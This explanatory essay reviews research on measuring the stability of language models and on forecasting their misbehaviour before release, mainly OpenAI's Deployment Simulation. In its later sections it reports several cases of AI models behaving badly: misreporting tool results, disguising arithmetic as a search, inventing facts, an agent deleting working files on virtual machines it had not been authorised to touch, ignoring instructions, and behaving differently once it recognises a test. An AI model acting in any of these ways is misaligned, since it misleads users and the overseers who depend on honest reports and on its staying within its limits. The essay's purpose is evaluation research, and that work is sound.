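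Two levels of accuracy and three levels of variance make six combinations, but only four have names. A model with 95% accuracy and a ratio of 2.5 fits none of the descriptions, although Laxman's decision rule would reject it because the rule checks variance first. The advice can also be odd, since Laxman would investigate the most accurate model but deploy one that scores 83%, which on average omits nearly three of the 16 critical facts.

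The results also don't show whether the cut-offs are in the right place. No model scored between 55% and 83%, so an accuracy cut-off of 60% or 80% would have produced the same classes. Laxman doesn't give a reason for choosing 70%.

The scheme rests on the claim that accuracy and predictability are independent. The correlation between accuracy and the variance ratio was −0.24, with a p-value of 0.56, and Laxman takes this as a demonstration of independence. But a high p-value only means that the data are compatible with no correlation, and with eight models they are compatible with almost anything. The standard way to get an interval is to transform the correlation so that its error roughly follows a bell curve:

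*z* = artanh(−0.24) = −0.245, with a standard error of 1/√(8 − 3) = 0.447.

Going 1.96 standard errors each way and transforming back gives a 95% interval of about −0.81 to 0.56, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or fairly strongly positive. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of eight models would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

The weak correlation also depends heavily on Gemini Flash. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.7 among the other seven models, so the less accurate models tended to be more erratic. Seven or eight models are too few to show whether accuracy and stability are independent, but the correlation without Gemini Flash gives little reason to think they are.

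The classes are based on a single case and a small number of models, which Laxman lists as limitations. The variance ratio was also close to 1 for all the models during the first 29 turns, and Scout became divergent only when it had to write the summary. On any earlier turn, the same scheme would have classified it as convergent.

### The point at which a model collapses

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made problems progressively harder and recorded when each model began to fail. A language model altered 100 grade-school mathematics problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the results, and four models answered the remaining 4,473 tests.

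Six of the changes should leave the answer the same: paraphrasing, spelling errors and other noise, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, and added instructions that conflict with the task. The conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator. The seventh change makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should point this out.

The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's own score on the unaltered problems. That threshold is 0.784 for OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 0.98 on the unaltered problems, and 0.578 for Microsoft's small phi4-mini, which scored 0.723.

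| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Noise | None | None | None | Level 2 |
| Formatting | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Padding | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Unanswerable problem | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

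This is more useful than one grade for the whole model. An insurer that receives long, rambling letters would have good reason to avoid GPT-4o mini, and one that receives badly typed letters would have reason to worry about phi4-mini. The table also shows that all four models eventually failed when given conflicting instructions.

For most of the changes, the level depends on how many characters differ from the original, not on difficulty. For unanswerable problems, the five levels are different kinds of problem. For example, level 3 problems require information nobody can have yet, and level 5 problems have an impossible premise. phi4-mini's "collapse" at a later level therefore doesn't mean that it handled more of the same change. GPT-4o mini also graded all the responses to unanswerable problems, including its own.

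A threshold of 80% is lenient for a good model. o4-mini could fall from 98% to 79% without collapsing, although its errors would have increased tenfold. Golsefid gives no intervals for the collapse points, and the rule is prone to false alarms because it puts the collapse point at the first of five levels where accuracy falls below the threshold. Each combination of change and level has only about 128 tests. If GPT-4o mini's true accuracy were four points above its threshold at every level, and the levels were independent, it would still have about a 55% chance of appearing to collapse at one or more levels.

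Golsefid also publishes a score called Stability:

Stability = Σᵢ (*correctᵢ* × *changeᵢ*) / Σᵢ *changeᵢ*,

where *correctᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (with partial credit on the unanswerable problems), and *changeᵢ* is the share of the text that differs from the original. Despite its name, this is a weighted accuracy, in which heavily altered problems count for more. If every problem were altered to the same extent, it would be ordinary accuracy. Nothing in the formula compares the model's answer with its answer to the original problem.

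A model can get a higher Stability score than another even when formatting changes affect it more. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.893 on the original problems to 0.812 for Stability after formatting changes, while phi4-mini barely changed, going from 0.723 to 0.732.

Golsefid sorts each model's results into four regions (stable, robust, unstable and failure), with a Stability of 0.80 separating good results from bad. phi4-mini scores below 0.80 even on unaltered problems. Golsefid writes that all four models' results for paraphrasing, noise and formatting fall in the stable or robust regions, but phi4-mini's scores of 0.685, 0.472 and 0.732 are all below 0.80.

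### Three labels that don't translate

| | CreditAudit | Laxman | Golsefid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | System prompt | Nothing, the conversation repeats | The problem |
| What decides the class | Spread of average scores | Accuracy and a ratio of variances | Drop in accuracy |
| Source of the cut-offs | The other models | Fixed numbers | The model's own baseline |
| Can every model get the best class? | No | Yes | Yes |
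| Repeats of an unchanged test | None | 50 | Three, for the original problems only |
| Interval for the class | None | None | None |

A model rated AAA may not be IDEAL or resistant to collapse, because the three schemes measure different things. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separately reports stability from run to run (sampling stability) and stability across conditions (perturbation stability). Lee and Park (2026) tested another kind of stability in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* by feeding models their own earlier output and recording how often they reversed their decisions. The reversal rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.85 across models, and a model could look consistent on repeated runs but often reverse itself in this test.

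A model can get opposite stability labels on different tasks, even when the measure is the same. Karmakar and Chatterjee recorded the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy under four versions of a prompt. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the gap was 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 50.0 for Mistral-7B. When the task was to sort news stories by topic, it was 61.0 for Qwen and 37.4 for Mistral, so neither model was more stable on both tasks.

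### What a defensible class needs

A stability class is useful if another tester could apply the same rule to fresh data and would probably reach the same label. "Stable" alone is too vague to check, so the label needs to state the task, the conditions and the kind of stability. For example, if a label says "gives the same decision on English claim letters when staff reword the question", another tester can try to reproduce the result, and a deployer can see that it doesn't cover Polish letters or a new system prompt.

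The tester also has to set the cut-off before seeing the results, preferably based on the consequences of errors. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 letters a month and its staff can deal with complaints about 500 inconsistent decisions. That would justify a cut-off of 5%, whichever other models are on the market. A tester who has already picked a cut-off from a convenient gap in the results, as might easily happen with Laxman's eight models, should try it on new models or new cases before relying on it.

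The insurer can run each letter through the model once with each of two wordings and count the letters on which the decision changes. It calls the model stable if the 95% upper bound on the rate of changed decisions is below 5%, and unstable if the 95% lower bound is above 5%. Otherwise, the model's class is undetermined.

| Letters tested | Changed decisions: stable | Changed decisions: undetermined | Changed decisions: unstable |
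|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Not possible | 0–5 | 6 or more |
| 100 | 0–1 | 2–9 | 10 or more |
| 400 | 0–12 | 13–27 | 28 or more |

With 50 letters, a model can't be classed as stable even if it never changes its decision. With 100, a model that changes its decision on 4% of the letters is undetermined, although a scheme without intervals would class it as stable. When a model is undetermined, the insurer can either test more letters or treat it as unstable for now. Most of CreditAudit's grades would fall into the undetermined class.

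The count in the table includes random variation, so the insurer still needs to rerun the test unchanged before attributing the differences to wording. When Faghih and colleagues tested the small Qwen model on TruthfulQA, 17.2% of results differed between wordings and 6.6% differed between repeats, so more than a third of the apparent effect of wording would have occurred without rewording.

Accuracy should be reported separately from the stability class. Laxman's labels combine the two, which makes it hard to tell whether a DIVERGENT model needs more consistent output or more accurate answers. Separate figures would still expose a model like Gemini Flash, which refused consistently.

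### Sorting the tasks instead of the models

Faghih and colleagues label individual questions. They typically wrote seven to ten versions of each question, all with the same meaning, and gave them to more than 20 models. They call a question reliable for a model if the model answers every version correctly, brittle if it gets only some right, and absent if it gets none right. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU, and between 20% and 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and a test of tool use.

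Testing too few versions of a question makes a model look more stable than it is, as does testing with too few runs. A model that answers each of seven versions correctly with probability 0.9 has a 48% chance of getting them all right, in which case the question counts as reliable. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that "reliable" means only that the model succeeded on the versions they tried.

Still, a list of brittle letters is more useful to an insurer than a grade for the model, because the list may show a pattern, such as the handwritten attachments in the earlier example.

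## Are more capable models also more stable?

If more accurate models were also more stable, the insurer could buy the most accurate one it can afford and ignore stability classes. Some evidence suggests they are. Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models changed their answers less often when the answer options were reordered. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared six sizes of the Qwen 3 model, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and found that the larger ones were both more accurate and more stable when questions were paraphrased. Letting the models reason at length improved both accuracy and stability, though many answers still changed. The evidence is more mixed for agents, which take many steps to finish a task.

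### Two years of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They concluded that accuracy had risen steadily over 24 months but overall reliability only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

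As of late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still has the same 15 models. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it doesn't yet cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Averaged over both benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest accuracy, at 80.0%, and an overall reliability of 0.85. GPT-5.5 has 71.1% accuracy and a reliability of 0.84, which puts it sixth. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability of 0.69.

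More accurate models in this table also tend to be more reliable. The correlation across the 15 models is about 0.92, but reliability rises by only about 0.026 for every ten points of accuracy. Predictability (the Brier score for stated confidence) accounts for more than three-quarters of the reliability gain between Claude 3 Haiku and the top-ranked agent.

Newer agents can have better Brier scores without being better at predicting their own failures. An agent that always states 90% confidence would improve its Brier score from 0.32 to 0.79 if its accuracy rose from Haiku's 16.7% to the top agent's 74.6%. Discrimination, which measures whether confidence separates successes from failures, sometimes got worse. On GAIA, it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

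Consistency, the average of the scores for outcomes, actions and cost, has changed much less than accuracy. The figures below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and *GPT-5.2* page.

| Older to newer model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
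| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.89 |

Consistency rose in all five comparisons, but Princeton researchers report that two other upgrades, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.61 for consistency on GAIA, and it was the least consistent of all 15 models in both the mix and the order of its actions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that more capable models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

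### Small models that fail every time

They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Claude 3 Haiku is the extreme case, and its consistency comes mostly from failing the same tasks repeatedly. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, its outcome consistency is 0.84, level with the best models, but its accuracy is 12.9%.

Gemini 3.5 Flash also scores 0.84, with 79.2% accuracy. The earlier formula, which adjusts for accuracy, lowers Haiku's score to 0.64 and Gemini's to 0.76. Applying it to all 15 models raises the correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency on GAIA from about 0.31 to 0.52. With so few models, the 95% interval for the 0.52 correlation runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.82, so accuracy and consistency are probably linked, but the link could be weak or strong.

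Rescaling makes less difference on τ-bench. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an outcome consistency of 0.761 at 20.5% accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 0.79 at 82.1%. Rescaling lowers these to 0.63 and 0.64. Neither figure is precise, because they come from only 26 tasks.

Two models near the top of the GAIA table best show why stability should be measured separately from accuracy. GPT-5.5 has 62.8% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.60, while the agent ranked first for reliability has 68.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.84. The six-point difference in accuracy can't explain the difference in consistency. Chance can't explain it either, because with 165 tasks the standard error of each consistency score is at most about 0.04. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would think the two models were fairly similar.

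### Where the Princeton researchers could be wrong

Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons for doubting their own conclusion. First, their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Second, accuracy might become so high that reliability stops mattering. This objection is behind their threshold of 99.9% to 99.999%. Third, reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

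They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so reliability would not rise in a straight line. Going from 90% to 99% would take as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. If that is right, the fair comparison is between the percentage cuts in errors and in unreliability that each upgrade brought. Reliability lagged badly from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro on GAIA, where the error rate halved but unreliability fell by less than a fifth. It hardly lagged from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, where errors fell by 48% and unreliability by 42%.

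In the paper's appendix, Rabanser and colleagues also reply to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They argue that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks, so models will stay well short of perfect on them.

That is true of research but doesn't help the insurer much, because its claim letters don't get harder when the benchmarks do. A model that handles 99.99% of the letters correctly may not need a stability class. A model that handles 95% correctly would make 500 errors in every 10,000 letters, and it would matter a great deal to the insurer whether they fell on the same kinds of letter each month.

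### Choosing between gambles

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* provides the best evidence that newer models are more stable. In it, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues have models choose between a gamble and a sure amount. The gamble pays 20 tokens (play money, not pieces of text) or nothing with equal probability, for an average of 10. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and the model makes each choice 50 times. The researchers use its answers to estimate its switching point, the sure amount at which it is equally likely to choose either option. A model that maximises the average payout switches at about 9.5.

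Run-to-run stability is the standard deviation of that switching point. To measure stability across conditions, the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter and took the largest difference between the switching points. They varied the order of the options, the reply format, and whether the eleven choices appeared together or separately. They also wrote 37 rewordings and 31 versions with an added sentence, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer.

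The first test covered 15 OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Both kinds of spread shrank with nearly every generation, and within each generation the larger models varied less. The second test covered four current models from different companies.

| Spread of the switching point, in tokens | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
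| Rewordings | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentences | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choices together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models on every row of the table, where the figures are spreads and a larger spread means less stability. The paper's text describes it as substantially more stable than the other three, which must be a slip. The rows for rewordings and added sentences also leave out the most variable fifth of the versions.

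Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they increasingly calculate the average payouts and choose the larger one. This calculation gives the same answer however the question is phrased. Their evidence is that older models moved closer to the average payout when they saw all the choices together or explained their reasoning, both of which make the arithmetic easier. In a realistic scenario about a teachers' pension fund, however, Opus 5 calculated the averages and then weighed other considerations, such as the harm to retirees if the fund fell short.

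Models can also be stable when they follow a rule about avoiding disaster rather than one about averages. In some scenarios, the bad outcome of the gamble triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing. Rewording these prompts shifted the answers of models that avoided the gamble by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. When the prompt didn't make clear whether caution was called for, the shifts were 0.15 to 0.24.

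A model that is stable on one gamble also may not be stable on gambles of other sizes. When the researchers raised the average payout from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to discounting the gamble by about 8% for risk, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's discount rose from about 5% to 15%. Two less capable models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral. More caution with larger sums may be sensible, but testing only the $10 gamble would not have revealed the change.

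Newer models aren't always more stable either. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Its predecessor, Opus 5, refused none of 17,750 calls. The refusals seem to come from a safety filter, but a deployer would still have to deal with them.

### Research tasks that take hours

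*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer tasks. Each of its 36 tasks gives the agent a program that works but performs poorly, and between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. Scores run from 0, for no improvement, to 1. Each model attempted every task three times. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the three scores on each task, then averaged it across tasks.

| Model | Average score | Average spread |
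|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | 0.114 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.52 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.154 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.45 | 0.189 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.43 | 0.127 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.36 | 0.158 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that stability and capability are correlated but not identical. Across the 11 models in their stability analysis, the correlation between score and spread is about −0.58, so better models tended to vary less. Most of that relationship comes from Opus 4.6, which scored very high and varied very little; without it, the correlation weakens to −0.22. They also write that Opus 4.6 had less than half the spread of the other top-five models, but their figures don't support this, since even Kimi's spread is less than double that of Opus 4.6.

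Average scores are higher in the stability analysis than in the main results, where Opus 4.6 gets 0.68, so the two apparently use different runs or tasks. Some of the stability may also come from scores reaching the top or bottom of the scale. In the main results, Opus 4.6 averaged 1.00 on four tasks, which left no visible room for its runs to differ. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored zero in every run on 11 tasks, so its scores on those tasks were also stable.

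In two other agent studies, the more capable model also varied less, but both are weak evidence. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate model and used the fewest different sequences of actions per task, 2.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. But task difficulty affected both accuracy and consistency. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 varied less than GPT-5-mini at writing fast code for graphics chips. Most of its "runs" were different versions of the agent, so they show little about how much the same agent varies when it repeats a task.

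### What could reconcile these results

Task length could partly explain why recent models barely vary on gambles but vary a lot on GAIA. A gamble takes one decision, while a GAIA question may take dozens, and small differences can add up. If a model makes the same decision 99% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, a 50-step job will go exactly the same way only 61% of the time. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 took far more steps than most of the other models in *AUTOLAB* and had the steadiest scores. Agents that keep testing their work can recover from an early mistake.

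The answer also depends on the metric. Outcome consistency rates constant failure as stable, so a series of models that improved from very poor to mediocre could seem to lose stability just because they no longer failed at everything. The gamble test avoids this problem because it doesn't count any answer as right or wrong. However, three of the four current models have spreads so close to zero that the test can hardly distinguish them.

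How precisely a task specifies what to do could explain most of the evidence. Gambles have a simple rule, and most recent models apply it with hardly any variation. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which has fixed tools and a company policy, but hardly at all on the open-ended GAIA. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly found, in 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, that the clarity of the task specification affected consistency more than the choice of model did. The insurer may therefore gain more stability by writing a clearer rule for incomplete claims than by paying for a larger model. *AUTOLAB* fits this explanation less well because its tasks leave the method open, although its scores measure only the final result.

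### The comparison that would decide

A better test would compare several sizes of one model family at equal accuracy. The tester would run them in the same harness and adjust the difficulty until each solved about 70% of its tasks. For claims work, the tester could vary the number of documents in a file. At 70% accuracy, every model's outcome consistency can range from 0.16 to 1, so the formula gives none an advantage. If the larger models still scored higher, capability would be adding stability beyond what accuracy explains; otherwise, their apparent advantage in other tests would come from accuracy.

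The tester would then run the comparison in four versions: a single decision and a 50-step job, each with and without a clear rule. If the larger models' advantage disappeared in the long jobs, length would be the reason. If it disappeared wherever there was no clear rule, the reason would be the missing rule. With 100 tasks and 20 runs of each, every version takes 2,000 runs per model. The harness has to stay the same throughout because changing it can affect results more than anything else being tested. Xu and colleagues raised Kimi K2.6's average on 25 tasks from 0.21 to 0.64 by switching harnesses.

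The closest evidence so far comes from two agents in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) that each solved about a quarter of their tasks. On a measure of how similarly an agent behaves from one task to the next, GPT-4o scored 0.814 and an agent built on Llama-405B scored 0.071. But all three proprietary systems in the study scored at least 0.77, while all three Llama agents, which ran in a harness called SWE-agent, scored below 0.09. The gap may therefore come more from the harness than from the models.

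## Do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

Every result so far comes from a test, but the insurer needs to know what the model will do with next month's letters. Checking whether a test predicts that requires making a forecast before release and comparing it with what happens afterwards. None of the three schemes for stability classes included such a check. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, and it concerns how often models misbehave rather than how stable they are.

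OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method, called Deployment Simulation, in June. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the details. The developer replays old conversations with the new model:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
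2. Remove the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count how often each known misbehaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, count again in the same way on real conversations and compare.

Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, counts cases of the misbehaviour by grading each reply against a fixed description of it. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, because simulating several didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials.

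Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations covered four releases of the "Thinking" models, which reason before answering, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, 11 were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were dishonest, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They excluded business accounts, access through other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would behave for an insurer that sends it scanned letters.

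The research team registered a forecast for each behaviour on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They replaced these forecasts on 20 April, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. However, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How close the forecasts came

A forecast's error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. According to OpenAI, the median error across all the forecasts was 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times larger.

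The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three poor ones.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
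| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A service that handled 10 million messages a day would have 50 failures a day at that rate. Even 200,000 replies without a failure only rule out rates above about 1 in 67,000, by the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of tests.

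The search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in those ChatGPT conversations. They describe the result as encouraging but limited.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI also tests its models on difficult prompts, chosen from real conversations because earlier models handled them badly. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the difficult prompts about graphic violence, but only about 0.014% of its replies in ordinary use contained such content.

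Difficult prompts could still show whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared them with Deployment Simulation on the 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was right in nine out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven.

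A developer can't count on 92%, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts were right in 16.

Assuming that nothing will change takes much less work than running the simulation. The simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), because its bad forecast about invented facts cancelled out its very good one about tools. The original March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The April forecasts did beat the difficult prompts, but only narrowly (p = 0.047) once the researchers had corrected errors they found after seeing the outcomes.

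In the published figures, the simulation predicted that the rates of eight behaviours would change by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's actual rates. It got the direction right for five. For the other three, shown in the last three rows of the table, it predicted a fall, which would have been an improvement, but the rate rose.

It helps to simulate the old model as well and compare the two simulations, since errors that affect both will cancel out. Williams and colleagues did this when they scored the direction of changes. The simulated harassment rate barely changed, from 37.6 cases per 100,000 replies for the old model to 36.5 for the new one, and the real change was also small.

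### Why the forecasts miss

A forecast can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because people use the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.4 through the same model. Since the messages came from people using GPT-5.4, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. They measured the effect of changed use by comparing these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

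Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's software, and they have since fixed this. This is fairly good news because engineers can improve a simulation but can't stop users from changing their habits. But the four releases were similar chat models, so they only mildly tested the effect of changes in use. A new tool or product could change people's requests much more.

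Later results are less reassuring. In its July system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations and again found that simulation alone produced a median error of 1.5 times. OpenAI had also changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. To show that its forecasts are accurate, a developer has to keep the old measurements running long enough to check them.

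### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects. If the insurer replays an old claim with a live payment tool, the new model could pay the customer again. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to outside services.

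They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, about the rate expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with a newer model as judge, OpenAI reports 42%.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored staff use. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and removed working files from them. Some of the tasks replayed in the simulation came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not a pure forecast.

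OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A note added six days after publication warns that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

### What outsiders can do

Outside testers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. These averages are not comparable with the median of 1.5. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour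 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Predictions from chat data as old as WildChat are surprisingly good, but their accuracy depends on the behaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found prediction errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with agents' work, such as misreporting a tool's output. WildChat contains little of that work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

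Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger loss for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, which is hard to judge from the reply alone.

Unlike outside testers, the insurer can test a new model on its own letters, which provide evidence that public chats could not. It can run last month's 10,000 letters through the model and compare the results with its clerks' final decisions. If there were no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for letters like those would be 0.03%.

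### When the model can tell that it is a test

A forecast will also be wrong if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking whether each came from real use or a test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and nearly 100% of the traditional tests. The traditional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

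These figures are evidence that the transcripts contain clues, but they don't measure whether the model noticed them while working or changed its behaviour. Its written reasoning is more direct evidence of that. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of tests designed to catch misbehaviour, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The grader also judged that such thoughts had affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations. In a separate research post, OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

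Models' awareness of being tested has become a bigger problem with newer models. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so the true rate of awareness may be higher. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this limited what its tests of Astra could show. The UK AI Security Institute named Astra's awareness of being in a simulation as the main limitation of its pre-release results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). November's GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

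A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model may follow the rules because it expects someone to check, or break them because it believes nothing in the simulation is real. Bad behaviour at least gives the tester something to investigate, but good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave after release.

Real conversations are the best available remedy because they contain the same clues as actual use. However, the close match between 5.4% and 5.1% is for GPT-5.2, and newer models may detect differences that it missed. Agents also have more chances to detect something odd, because one task can involve hundreds of tool responses and each has to look real.

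### When the model changes under the same name

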